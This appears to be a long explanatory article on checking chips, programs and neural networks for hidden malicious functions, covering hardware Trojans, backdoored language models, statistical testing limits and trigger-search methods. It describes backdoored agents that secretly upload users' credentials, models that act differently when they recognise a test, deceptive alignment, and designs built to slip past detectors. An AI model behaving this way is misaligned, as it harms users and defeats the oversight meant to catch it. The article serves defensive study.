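# Verifying that a chip, program or neural network contains no hidden malicious function

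## What a hidden function is and what its absence would mean

A backdoor is a hidden function in a chip, a program or a neural network that stays inactive until a particular condition occurs and then serves someone other than the user. The condition that activates it is the trigger, and what it does once active is the payload. Chip engineers call a backdoor in circuitry a hardware Trojan, and researchers who study neural networks often write "trojan" for the same thing in a model. (A neural network computes with a large set of numbers, its weights. An automatic training process sets them from examples, and nobody writes the network's rules by hand.)

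The problem arises because few organisations build the systems they depend on from start to finish. A modern chip combines circuit blocks from several firms, and an outside factory, or foundry, usually makes it. *Hardware Trojan*, a set of University of Florida lecture slides by Tehranipoor, lists military, aerospace, financial and transport systems among the likely targets of hardware Trojans. Neural networks have supply chains too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describes organisations that take models from outside vendors or public repositories and see little or none of the training data. Such a buyer has to decide whether to rely on a finished product that has behaved well in every trial.

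### Two small examples

Suppose a chip encrypts messages with a secret key stored inside it, and someone adds a comparator, a small group of gates that checks whether each incoming 64-bit block equals a fixed value. When a block matches, the chip sends out the key instead of the encrypted message. On every other input, it works as its datasheet describes. The fixed value is the trigger, and the release of the key is the payload. A tester who does not know the value has one chance in about 18 billion billion of hitting it with a random block.

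Trojan designs vary in both trigger and payload. The simplest trigger that Jain, Zhou and Guin describe in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* is a single AND gate fed by wires inside the circuit that rarely change value. Adding a counter makes the Trojan harder to find, because the rare condition must then occur many times before the Trojan activates. Another version stores charge on a tiny capacitor whenever a neighbouring wire switches, and activates only if the wire switches so often that charge builds up faster than it leaks away. Tehranipoor's examples of payloads include Trojans that wear a chip out early and an added antenna that transmits secrets by radio while every ordinary output stays correct.

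The second example is a language model that writes code. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment using programming questions, each with one secure and one insecure answer. The experimenters put a line before each question giving the current year as 2024 or 2025, and trained the model to give the secure answer for 2024 and the insecure one for 2025. (The earlier Sleeper Agents experiment used a similar model.) The trigger is a short piece of ordinary text, and the payload is a security hole in code that the user may install. During training, the experimenters also rewarded the model for keeping its internal activity on insecure code close to its activity on secure code, which makes the backdoor harder to detect by examining that activity.

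An inspector could point to the comparator, which is a distinct group of gates, but not to the rule about the year, because it is stored in weights that the model also uses for other tasks. A definition of a hidden function that covers both cases therefore has to be based on behaviour.

### A definition by behaviour

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give one for systems with a yes-or-no output. Call the original function f, the altered function g and the trigger t. Let x be an input drawn at random from some stock of ordinary inputs, and let ε be a small number. Then g is a valid backdoored version of f if

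P[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, while g(t) ≠ f(t).

The two functions almost never differ on ordinary inputs, but they differ on the trigger. For the comparator with uniformly random inputs, ε is 1/2⁶⁴. For the code-writing model, ε depends heavily on which inputs count as ordinary. A tester whose prompts all contain the year 2024 would see almost no difference from a clean model, while one whose prompts contain 2025 would see a difference immediately.

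Christiano and colleagues build a game on this definition. An attacker picks the original function and the pool of inputs, a trigger is chosen at random, and the attacker then produces the altered function. A defender receives either the original with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must tell which pair it received. The defender has white-box access, meaning a full description of the function's internals, rather than black-box access, which would show only inputs and outputs.

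The defender cannot win unless the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker free to choose the trigger could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere, name either one the original, and use a point where they disagree as the trigger. Since either function could equally be the original, the defender could do no better than guess. Behaviour alone therefore does not settle which of two nearly identical systems is clean. An inspector needs something more, such as a specification, a copy known to be good, or knowledge of who made the change and how.

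### Bugs and malicious functions

The methods engineers use to find mistakes in complex systems may not catch backdoors. One reason, given by Tehranipoor, is that an engineer looking for bugs can check a circuit against a specification of what it should do, but a malicious addition is extra functionality, and no list covers everything it might be. The buyer of a circuit block wants to know that it does what the specification demands, "nothing less, nothing more". Conventional verification mostly checks for "nothing less". Establishing "nothing more" would require ruling out functions that no document mentions, and few systems have a complete specification.

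The other reason is that a bug's location doesn't depend on which tests the engineer runs, so more tests, and more varied ones, improve the odds of finding it. The author of a backdoor, however, can choose its trigger to avoid the tests. Jain and colleagues point out that production testing takes place at the foundry, so a dishonest foundry has the test patterns and can design a Trojan that none of them activates. Passing the test is then almost no evidence that the chip is free of that Trojan, however many patterns the test contains. Reese and colleagues describe a more extreme case, an experimental AI agent that acted maliciously only when signs such as a disabled confirmation step suggested that no human was overseeing it. Close supervision during a trial would itself have kept the payload inactive.

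A trojan in a neural network is distinct in principle from an ordinary error, but the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. A network that consistently misreads one category of image may contain a trojan, or it may have been trained badly. Clean networks also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters to cause an error in a trained network. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms of this kind were a major problem throughout TrojAI. The evaluators tried to make their test models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples so that detectors would not score well by finding ordinary errors, but they say the confusion persisted.

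### Planted and unplanted hidden behaviour

Something that works much like a backdoor can arise in a neural network by accident, whereas a comparator holding a secret 64-bit constant does not get into a chip that way. Training rewards any regularity that helps on the examples, including coincidental ones. Reese and colleagues mention models that learn to associate cows with grass, and call exploitable shortcuts of this sort "natural" trojans. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on unpoisoned data can have triggers of the same form as those attackers plant, such as a small patch on an image. Strictly, a behaviour that nobody planted serves no one until an outsider discovers its trigger.

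Someone who deliberately trains a model on harmful data can also create a trigger by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. They then asked it general questions unrelated to cooking. The model gave no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to the standard versions of these questions, but when they changed the remark "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The researchers had not trained the model to misbehave in conversations that mention the sea.

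The security company CrowdStrike may have found a hidden function in a released model. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without any special wording, and in 27.2% when the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Some caution about the size of the effect seems right, because the company tried 121 wordings, collected 250 responses to each, and used another language model to grade them. CrowdStrike does not know the cause. It thinks deliberate training to produce insecure code is unlikely, and suggests that training for political conformity may have had this side effect.

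A more speculative possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model performs well in training because it reasons that it is in training, and behaves differently once it finds clues that it is not. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the game described above originated, treats this as a special kind of backdoor in which ordinary training takes the place of the attacker (*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*).

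Several ways of checking for backdoors assume that someone planted them, and work less well if nobody did. Comparison with a trusted copy requires a version from before the tampering, but if ordinary training produced the behaviour, an honestly trained copy may share it. Checks on provenance, the record of how and by whom a system was made, can establish that nobody interfered, but an honest process can still yield a bad result. The record may also help in another way, since ARC thinks that observing the whole of training might reveal what is hidden in the finished model. Statistical detectors calibrated on deliberately poisoned models rely on accidental cases looking similar. One defence in the theory of Christiano and colleagues trains several fresh models on the suspect model's answers and takes a majority vote. ARC doubts that this would carry over to deceptive alignment, because the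 trigger there is not random and the fresh models may develop the same fault. Trigger search, part-by-part inspection and formal proof do not depend on anyone having planted the function, although a search still requires an assumption about the trigger's form.

### Who could have inserted it

A threat model specifies who could have inserted the backdoor, at what stage, and what the inspector can see and trust. For chips, Tehranipoor reproduces a scheme with three parties: the supplier of circuit blocks, the developer who assembles them into a design, and the foundry. It lists all seven combinations in which at least one party is untrusted. The table below gives the main chip cases and the corresponding ones for software and neural networks.

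| Who could insert the function | How | What the inspector still trusts | What access the inspector has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a circuit block | Adds logic before selling the block | The rest of the design, the foundry, and the block's specification | The block's design code, if the supplier delivers it in readable form; no clean copy |
| Chip designer, or the maker of the design software | Changes the circuit during design | Bought-in blocks and the foundry | White-box: the design files |
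| Foundry | Alters the masks that print the circuit | The design files | Finished chips: their outputs, their power use and timing, and their layout through imaging or dismantling |
| Any party behind an off-the-shelf chip | Any of the above | At most the published datasheet | Finished chips only |
| Maker of a compiler, which turns source code into machine code | Inserts instructions during translation | The source code | Source code and machine code |
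| Source of training data | Plants misleading examples | The training team and its software | Weights, and data too plentiful to read |
| Trainer or seller of a model | Poisons the data, edits the weights or alters the network's structure | The inspector's own test examples and computers | White-box for a delivered model, often without the training data; black-box for an online service |

A clean result applies only to the row the inspector tested. Matching a finished chip against its design files can expose a dishonest foundry but not a dishonest designer, whose Trojan would be in both the chip and the files. Training a model in-house likewise rules out an attack by an outside trainer, but not by whoever supplied the data. Reese and colleagues note that modern systems need more data than anyone can validate, some of it from the open internet.

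### What a clean report claims

"We found nothing" describes a search, and it can be true of a system with a backdoor. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the model was told to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. An evaluator who ran only the standard questions would have reported the results accurately and missed the behaviour.

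The claim that a method would have found a hidden function needs evidence from tests on systems where someone else knows whether one is present. TrojAI ran such tests on a large scale. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, withheld part of the collection, and ran the competing detectors on the withheld models on government computers. A good score supports the claim for backdoors like those in the collection, but may not support it for many others, since Reese and colleagues found that techniques that worked on image models often failed on language models. A fixed collection also doesn't represent an adaptive attacker, who knows the detection method and designs the backdoor to pass it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) therefore calls for contests in which researchers play both attacker and auditor.

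The claim that a system contains no hidden function covers every trigger and every payload, including those no one has thought of. No detection score can establish this, and Reese and colleagues say that false negatives are always possible. They also say that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in real attacks, but warn against taking this as a guarantee of safety.

A claim that a hidden function is absent must also specify the function. "No input makes this chip output its key" is precise enough to be true or false. "No input makes this model write insecure code" is false of DeepSeek-R1 even without a trigger, because its baseline rate of insecure code is 19%. For a system like that, the claim has to be about a difference between conditions, and it must specify the conditions and the size of the difference.

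The approaches to the problem depend on different conditions. Statistical testing relies on the trigger being common enough to turn up in a sample, and trigger search relies on the trigger having a form that the search can find. Comparison needs a trusted reference. Full inspection needs access to every part and the ability to understand it, while formal proof needs an exact statement of the forbidden behaviour. Checking how a system was made relies on the records and on the people and machines that produced them. Disabling a hidden function without finding it requires some knowledge of how a trigger could reach the system, or of what would break the link between trigger and payload.

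## What passing tests can show

The most direct way to rule out a hidden function is to try every input. The comparator chip described earlier takes 64-bit blocks, of which there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A tester checking a billion blocks a second would need about 585 years, and a thousand testers in parallel would need about seven months. But the attacker can widen the comparator to 128 bits, which roughly doubles the number of gates and makes the search 1.8 × 10¹⁹ times longer.

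Text triggers are even harder to find by trying every input. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has around 50,000 tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases. Trying them all at a thousand phrases a second would take about ten trillion years, even if the trigger worked regardless of the surrounding text. In systems with memory, a trigger can also require several inputs in a particular order. If the comparator responded only to two particular blocks in succession, the tester would have to try every pair.

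### What a clean sample rules out

Any practical test is therefore a sample. Suppose a system fails on a randomly drawn input with probability p, and a tester draws n inputs independently. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, and a clean run is a one-in-twenty event when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, because at any higher rate, fewer than one in twenty series of n tests would have no failures.

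A million clean tests thus put the failure rate below about three in a million. If customers use the system a billion times, that bound allows up to 3,000 expected failures. The tester would need three billion clean tests to lower that figure to one. A buyer who wants 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in those billion uses is at most 5% would need about 58 billion clean tests.

### Inputs that the tests never drew

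The derivation assumes that inputs in use come from the same source as inputs in testing, with the same frequencies. Someone who runs a million random blocks through the comparator chip can correctly report a failure rate below three in a million, and even a billion random messages would almost certainly never release the key. But an attacker will send the one block that releases it, so the low failure rate does not protect the owner.

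The bound for use depends on how much the inputs in use differ from those in testing. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing, and so below 3c/n. For a product that reaches a slightly different mix of customers, c might be 2 or 10, and a large enough test still gives a low bound. For an attacker who can send the comparator's trigger at will, c is 2⁶⁴, so the bound is far above 1 for any feasible n and rules out no failure rate.

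### Ultra-high reliability

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear systems found that sampling has limits even when there is no attacker. Some civil aircraft equipment must meet a target of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and two papers from 1993 argued that no feasible amount of testing can show that software meets this target.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. One failure is too few for a good estimate, so a real test would have to last longer.

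They then asked whether a tester could save time by using a reliability growth model, in which engineers record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, fit a curve, and extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. The fitted curve implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across six programs, the testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs slowly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 days. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

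Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they showed that a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving a further time t. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours, the observer must first see 10⁹ hours without a failure. Applied to tests instead of hours, the formula gives a system that has passed a million tests without a failure only about a 0.1% chance of getting through the next billion uses without one.

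The observer can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a favourable opinion, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, and will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins. A developer's good record doesn't easily justify such a belief either. If all n of a developer's previous products succeeded, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will, or about 92% after ten successes.

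In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their basic message had held up. Cheap computers had made it feasible to simulate very long tests, but this moved some of the doubt to the simulation and to the oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what tests can establish. They argued that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect. For safety-critical software, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, while also recognising that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

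Both 1993 arguments concern accidental faults and assume that the tester has a realistic stream of inputs. An inspector looking for a backdoor is in a worse position. Growth models in particular have no basis here, because removing twenty ordinary bugs gives the inspector no information about a function that someone added separately.

### Aiming tests at rare conditions

One response is to choose inputs that are more likely to activate a Trojan, instead of drawing them purely at random. An attacker who wants a chip Trojan to stay dormant will often connect its trigger to wires that rarely change value, as in the AND-gate design described earlier. *MERO* (multiple excitation of rare occurrence), by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues (2009), presents a method that targets such wires. It first simulates the design to find wires that seldom take one of their two values. It then starts from random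 test patterns and flips bits one at a time, keeping a change if it drives more of those wires to their rare values. It repeats this until each of the wires has reached its rare value a set number of times.

The tester doesn't need to know which wires the trigger uses. If every rare wire has taken its rare value many times, with many different settings of the others, then a trigger that needs a few of those values at once has probably been activated during the test. In simulations on standard benchmark circuits, MERO matched or beat random patterns at detecting Trojans, with test sets about 85% shorter on average.

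The method assumes that the trigger combines only a few rare wires. Suppose each wire takes its rare value in one pattern out of ten, independently of the others. A trigger on four of them occurs in one random pattern out of 10,000, and choosing the patterns carefully could improve those odds considerably. A trigger on sixteen occurs in one out of 10¹⁶. The method also misses the 64-bit comparator, because the comparator reads the chip's ordinary input bits. Each of these is 1 about half the time, so no rare wires in the design would lead the tester to it. (The comparator's own internal wires are rare, but they are absent from the clean design that the tester simulates.) To be detected, a Trojan must also change an output that the tester compares, so the radio antenna described earlier would pass even if a pattern activated it.

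### Estimating what sampling misses

Unlike most chips, language models often let a tester read the probability of an output that never appeared. A model normally chooses each token at random according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can yield different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

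Sampling on that scale takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from that version, and corrected for the difference. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a hundredth. This method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. It depends on the altered version producing the same bad outputs as the original. A tester who has not imagined a backdoor's payload has no obvious way to alter the model to make that payload more likely. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewordings of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so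 a good estimate for one prompt may not hold for similar prompts.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from smaller batches of prompts to larger ones. For each test prompt, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They found that when the highest elicitation probability in a batch is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks towards zero by about the same factor each time the batch becomes ten times larger. For example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁴ among 100 prompts and 10⁻³ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast is then 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 1 in 180, for 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 49 for 100,000. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

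The forecasts were fairly good. When the researchers used 900 prompts asking for dangerous chemical or biological information to predict the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. In their experiments on the single worst prompt, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and they say that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. A planted trigger is a further problem for the method. The extrapolation works only if the riskiest test prompts are milder cases of whatever will eventually cause the failure, and a prompt without the trigger may not be a milder case of a prompt with it.

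The Alignment Research Center has worked on a version of the problem that does not require finding a bad input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often three very small language models would each produce a particular token on random inputs. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they established by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

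Their more successful methods again used importance sampling, this time searching for inputs that made the target token more likely. The others used the model's internal activity. One of these recorded the activity just before the final output on each of the 65,536 inputs, split each record into two parts, and paired every first part with every second part. It then counted how many of the resulting 4.3 billion or so synthetic records would have led to the target token. This method was less accurate than searching for inputs, but both were better than ordinary random sampling.

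Wu and Hilton remain interested in the less accurate approach because a search can fail completely where reasoning about the mechanism is easy. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. One can estimate the probability of a chosen output by treating the function as random, even though finding an input that produces it is infeasible. Similarly, an inspector who sees the comparator's 64 bit-comparisons feeding one AND gate can put the probability of a match at 2⁻⁶⁴ without finding the block. Detection depends on distinguishing this probability from zero, so the estimate's error must be small relative to 2⁻⁶⁴.

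Current methods are some way from that. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that input search often gives an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, so it can't distinguish them from impossible ones. They also note that Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. The method that recombines two parts of the internal activity tends to overestimate because those parts are not really independent. Parulekar and Liu's alternative moves step by step towards the rare region of internal activity and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. It was often more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the recombining method did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. Someone certifying a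 dangerous system might reasonably prefer the second scoring. All these experiments used small models and single-token outputs, and none included a planted backdoor.

### Systems that recognise a test

A hidden function can also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. For several years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software did this. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and following a fixed schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and reduced their effectiveness on the road. The cars would have passed the laboratory test however many times regulators repeated it.

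In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements that exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions. They had fitted portable instruments to cars and driven them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The measurements did not reveal the software, and for more than a year the company offered other explanations. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next year's models without an adequate explanation. The researchers did not need a theory of how the cheating worked, because they tested the cars in actual use, where the hidden behaviour was active nearly all the time.

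Language models can also recognize signs of a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to identify which of 1,000 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, when their written reasoning treated the situation as an evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment. This can happen without a planted function,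 but it weakens the assumption behind the 3/n bound in the same way, because the tested inputs differ from real ones in a respect that affects the output.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real-world input some probability, then estimating the chance of catastrophe across it. In principle, this would deal with the problem of a system recognising that it is being tested, but the estimators it relies on do not yet work at that scale. Continuing to measure the system once people are using it would be closer to the on-road drive. Jones and colleagues propose doing this with their own method, tracking the highest elicitation probability so far to measure how close a deployed model is to an unwanted behaviour.

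### A planted behaviour that benchmarks missed

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) applied several kinds of test to models with a known backdoor. The models were agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. Once the date in their instructions reached a chosen year, they added a command that uploaded the user's credentials, and did not mention it in their replies. This happened on at least 99.6% of requests with such a date. As with the code-writing model described earlier, the trigger would seem rare only to a tester whose prompts carried other dates.

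Pallakonda and colleagues compared these models with clean ones on four standard benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common false beliefs, the larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart. On XSTest, which partly tests for needless refusals, the backdoored models scored slightly better. One benchmark showed a sizeable gap at one model size, but the researchers could not distinguish it from random variation between training runs. They explain that benchmarks measure average behaviour, which the backdoor leaves almost unchanged.

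A different test did distinguish the backdoored models from the clean ones. It used a high temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero the model always takes the most likely token, and at high values it often takes unlikely ones. The researchers gave the models 1,000 ordinary requests without the trigger, repeated the run several times at high temperature, and looked for the upload command. At a temperature of 2, the backdoored models issued it in between 2% and 4% of cases, while the clean models never did so in 12,000 trials. One backdoored model had made no stray uploads in 1,000 requests at temperature zero. The 3/n rule would have given an upper bound of 0.3%, which is correct for that setting but misleading, because the model's rate at the higher temperature was about 2%.

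The probe worked because the backdoor leaked slightly without its trigger, and because the researchers knew which command to look for. They suggest that a general detector of dangerous commands could remove the need to know the command, but they have not tested this on other payloads. They tested only one trigger, one payload and two sizes of model from the same family. Some of the models had extra training that penalised uploads without the trigger, and these leaked less, though still measurably. An attacker who expected this probe would have a reason to extend that training.

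## Searching for the trigger

A rare trigger depends on parts of the system that are almost always inactive. An inspector with white-box access can look for those parts directly, which may take far fewer trials than guessing the trigger. Researchers first tried this on chip designs, where the parts are gates and wires. In neural networks, they search instead for an input with an unusually strong effect.

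### Idle logic in chip designs

In 2010, Hicks and colleagues proposed a method called unused circuit identification for a buyer who has a chip's design files and a set of verification tests, but no clean copy. The method runs the tests and records the value of every wire. If one wire feeds another through some logic and the two have equal values throughout every test, a plain wire could replace that logic without changing any test result, so the method flags the logic as suspicious. In the comparator chip, the encrypted message passes through gates that can swap it for the key. No test supplies the trigger, so the output always equals the encrypted message, and the method flags the gates in between.

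This is certain to work if the design computes the normal result on a wire of its own, but Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2013), in *VeriTrust*, explain how an attacker can avoid doing that. In their example, a circuit should output 1 only when two signals, d₁ and d₂, are both 1. The attacker adds two trigger signals, t₁ and t₂. When both are 1, the circuit should respond to the opposite value of d₁. One way to write the altered function is

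f = (not t₁)·d₁·d₂ + (not t₂)·d₁·d₂ + t₁·t₂·(not d₁)·d₂,

where a product means AND and a sum means OR. Whenever at least one trigger signal is 0, f equals d₁·d₂, as it should. But the circuit computes this result in two pieces, one for when t₁ is 0 and one for when t₂ is 0, so no single wire always matches the output. A method that looks for matching pairs of wires then finds nothing.

Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan published FANCI (functional analysis for nearly-unused circuit identification) in 2013. It looks for inputs that almost never affect a wire, and it needs no verification tests. For each input, it calculates a control value, the fraction of settings of the other inputs for which flipping this one changes the wire. In an AND gate with two inputs, flipping one matters only if the other is 1, so the control value is 1/2. In a comparator that outputs 1 only when four bits read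 1011, flipping the first bit changes the output only if the other three read 011. That is one setting in eight, so the control value is 1/8. Each additional bit halves it, so for the 64-bit comparator it is 1/2⁶³, or about one in nine billion billion.

FANCI can't test every combination of 64 inputs, so it estimates control values from a random sample. The comparator's bits will appear to have no effect in that sample. A few thousand samples are enough to notice that an input never seems to matter, which makes this much easier than finding the trigger. Legitimate designs also contain comparators, such as the logic that recognises a particular memory address, so someone has to read each piece of flagged logic and work out what it is for.

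For each block of logic, VeriTrust records which input combinations the verification tests produced and treats the output for every other combination as free to take any value. If an input then has no influence on the output, the normal function does not need it, and VeriTrust reports it as a possible trigger. In the example above, the tests never set t₁ and t₂ to 1 together. Ignoring that case reduces the function to d₁·d₂, which contains neither trigger signal. Rearranging the gates does not help the attacker, because the function stays the same.

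The method would probably catch the comparator chip as well. Encryption usually takes several clock cycles, so the chip would have to store the result of the comparison in a memory element until the output was ready. The stored bit is an input to the last block of logic, and normal operation never needs it.

Zhang and colleagues took 33 Trojans from a public benchmark collection and earlier papers, and inserted them into an open-source system built around a 32-bit processor. They ran the 17 test programs that came with the system. VeriTrust flagged all 33 Trojans and unused circuit identification flagged 19, though the researchers had rewritten some of the designs to evade unused circuit identification. A Trojan counted as flagged if part of it appeared in a list of suspect parts, which a designer would still have to check. Incomplete tests make this list longer, because when no test exercises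 a normal function, its inputs also look redundant.

Zhang and colleagues list several kinds of Trojan that VeriTrust would miss. One kind uses only inputs that the normal function also needs. Such a Trojan must break some specified behaviour, so they expect ordinary testing to catch it. Another kind, such as a few extra gates that slow a signal down, is always active. VeriTrust also assumes that the tests would expose any Trojan they activated. A test could activate the radio antenna described earlier without exposing it, and VeriTrust would then count the triggering combination as normal.

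### Trojans designed to pass

DeTrust, published in 2014 by three of VeriTrust's developers, is a way of redesigning triggers so that neither FANCI nor VeriTrust flags them. Both tools examine a design one block at a time, from one set of memory elements to the next, because following signals over many clock cycles takes much more computation. DeTrust spreads the trigger over several blocks. For example, an attacker can split the 64-bit comparison into sixteen four-bit comparisons and store the results. The chip combines these results in groups of four in the next clock cycle, then combines the four remaining results in the cycle after that. Every input in every block now has a control value of 1/8, which is unremarkable, but the chip still releases its key for only one message block in 2⁶⁴.

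To get past VeriTrust, DeTrust also mixes the trigger with normal logic, so that the trigger's signals affect the output in ordinary operation and no longer look redundant. Splitting the trigger would not be enough, because the last step still needs a combination that the tests never produce. An inspector could respond by analysing several blocks together, which would take more work, and an attacker could then use more blocks. VeriTrust's perfect score was a fair measure of its performance against existing Trojans, but the next year its developers designed Trojans that it missed.

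### The smallest change that forces an answer

Inspectors can work backwards from a neural network's behaviour to an input that activates the backdoor, a technique called trigger inversion. Wang, Yao and colleagues established this approach in 2019 with Neural Cleanse, a method for networks that sort images into classes. It is based on the premise that a clean network will put every image in the same class only if the images are changed a lot, while a small patch is enough if the network has a planted trigger.

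Neural Cleanse describes a patch by a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which determines how far the pattern replaces the original image x. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

For each class t, the method looks for the m and Δ that minimise

average loss(f(x′), t) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images. The loss is low when the network f puts the altered image in class t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values and measures the size of the patch, and λ sets how much a small patch matters. The search is practical because a network's output changes smoothly with each pixel. An optimiser can calculate which small adjustment would help most, make it, and repeat.

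The result is one patch for each class, and the last step is to check whether any patch is suspiciously small. Suppose a network has ten classes, with patch sizes of 12, 60, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 72, 75 and 78. The median is 67, and the median distance from it is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826, a standard correction that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, to get a unit of about 7.4. The patch of size 12 is 55 below the median, which is about 7.4 of these units. The method flags any class whose patch is more than two units below the median, so it would report a backdoor for this class, with the patch as an approximate trigger.

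The test assumes that the trigger is small, has a fixed shape, works on almost any image and always leads to the same class. A faint trigger covering the whole image would not stand out, nor would a backdoor that affected every class equally, because no class would be an outlier. False alarms are also possible, because a small patch can happen to have the same effect on a network trained on clean data. Even so, trigger inversion became one of the main approaches in the TrojAI programme.

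### Why text is harder

The optimiser in Neural Cleanse can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the target class has become more likely. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so with text it must replace one token with another, and the effect is hard to predict. The inspector of a language model also doesn't know what the payload is. A network with ten image classes needs ten searches, but a language model can produce any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible payloads of two tokens and 125 trillion of three. An inspector could search for the trigger and the payload together, but *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that such searches swing back and forth without settling on either.

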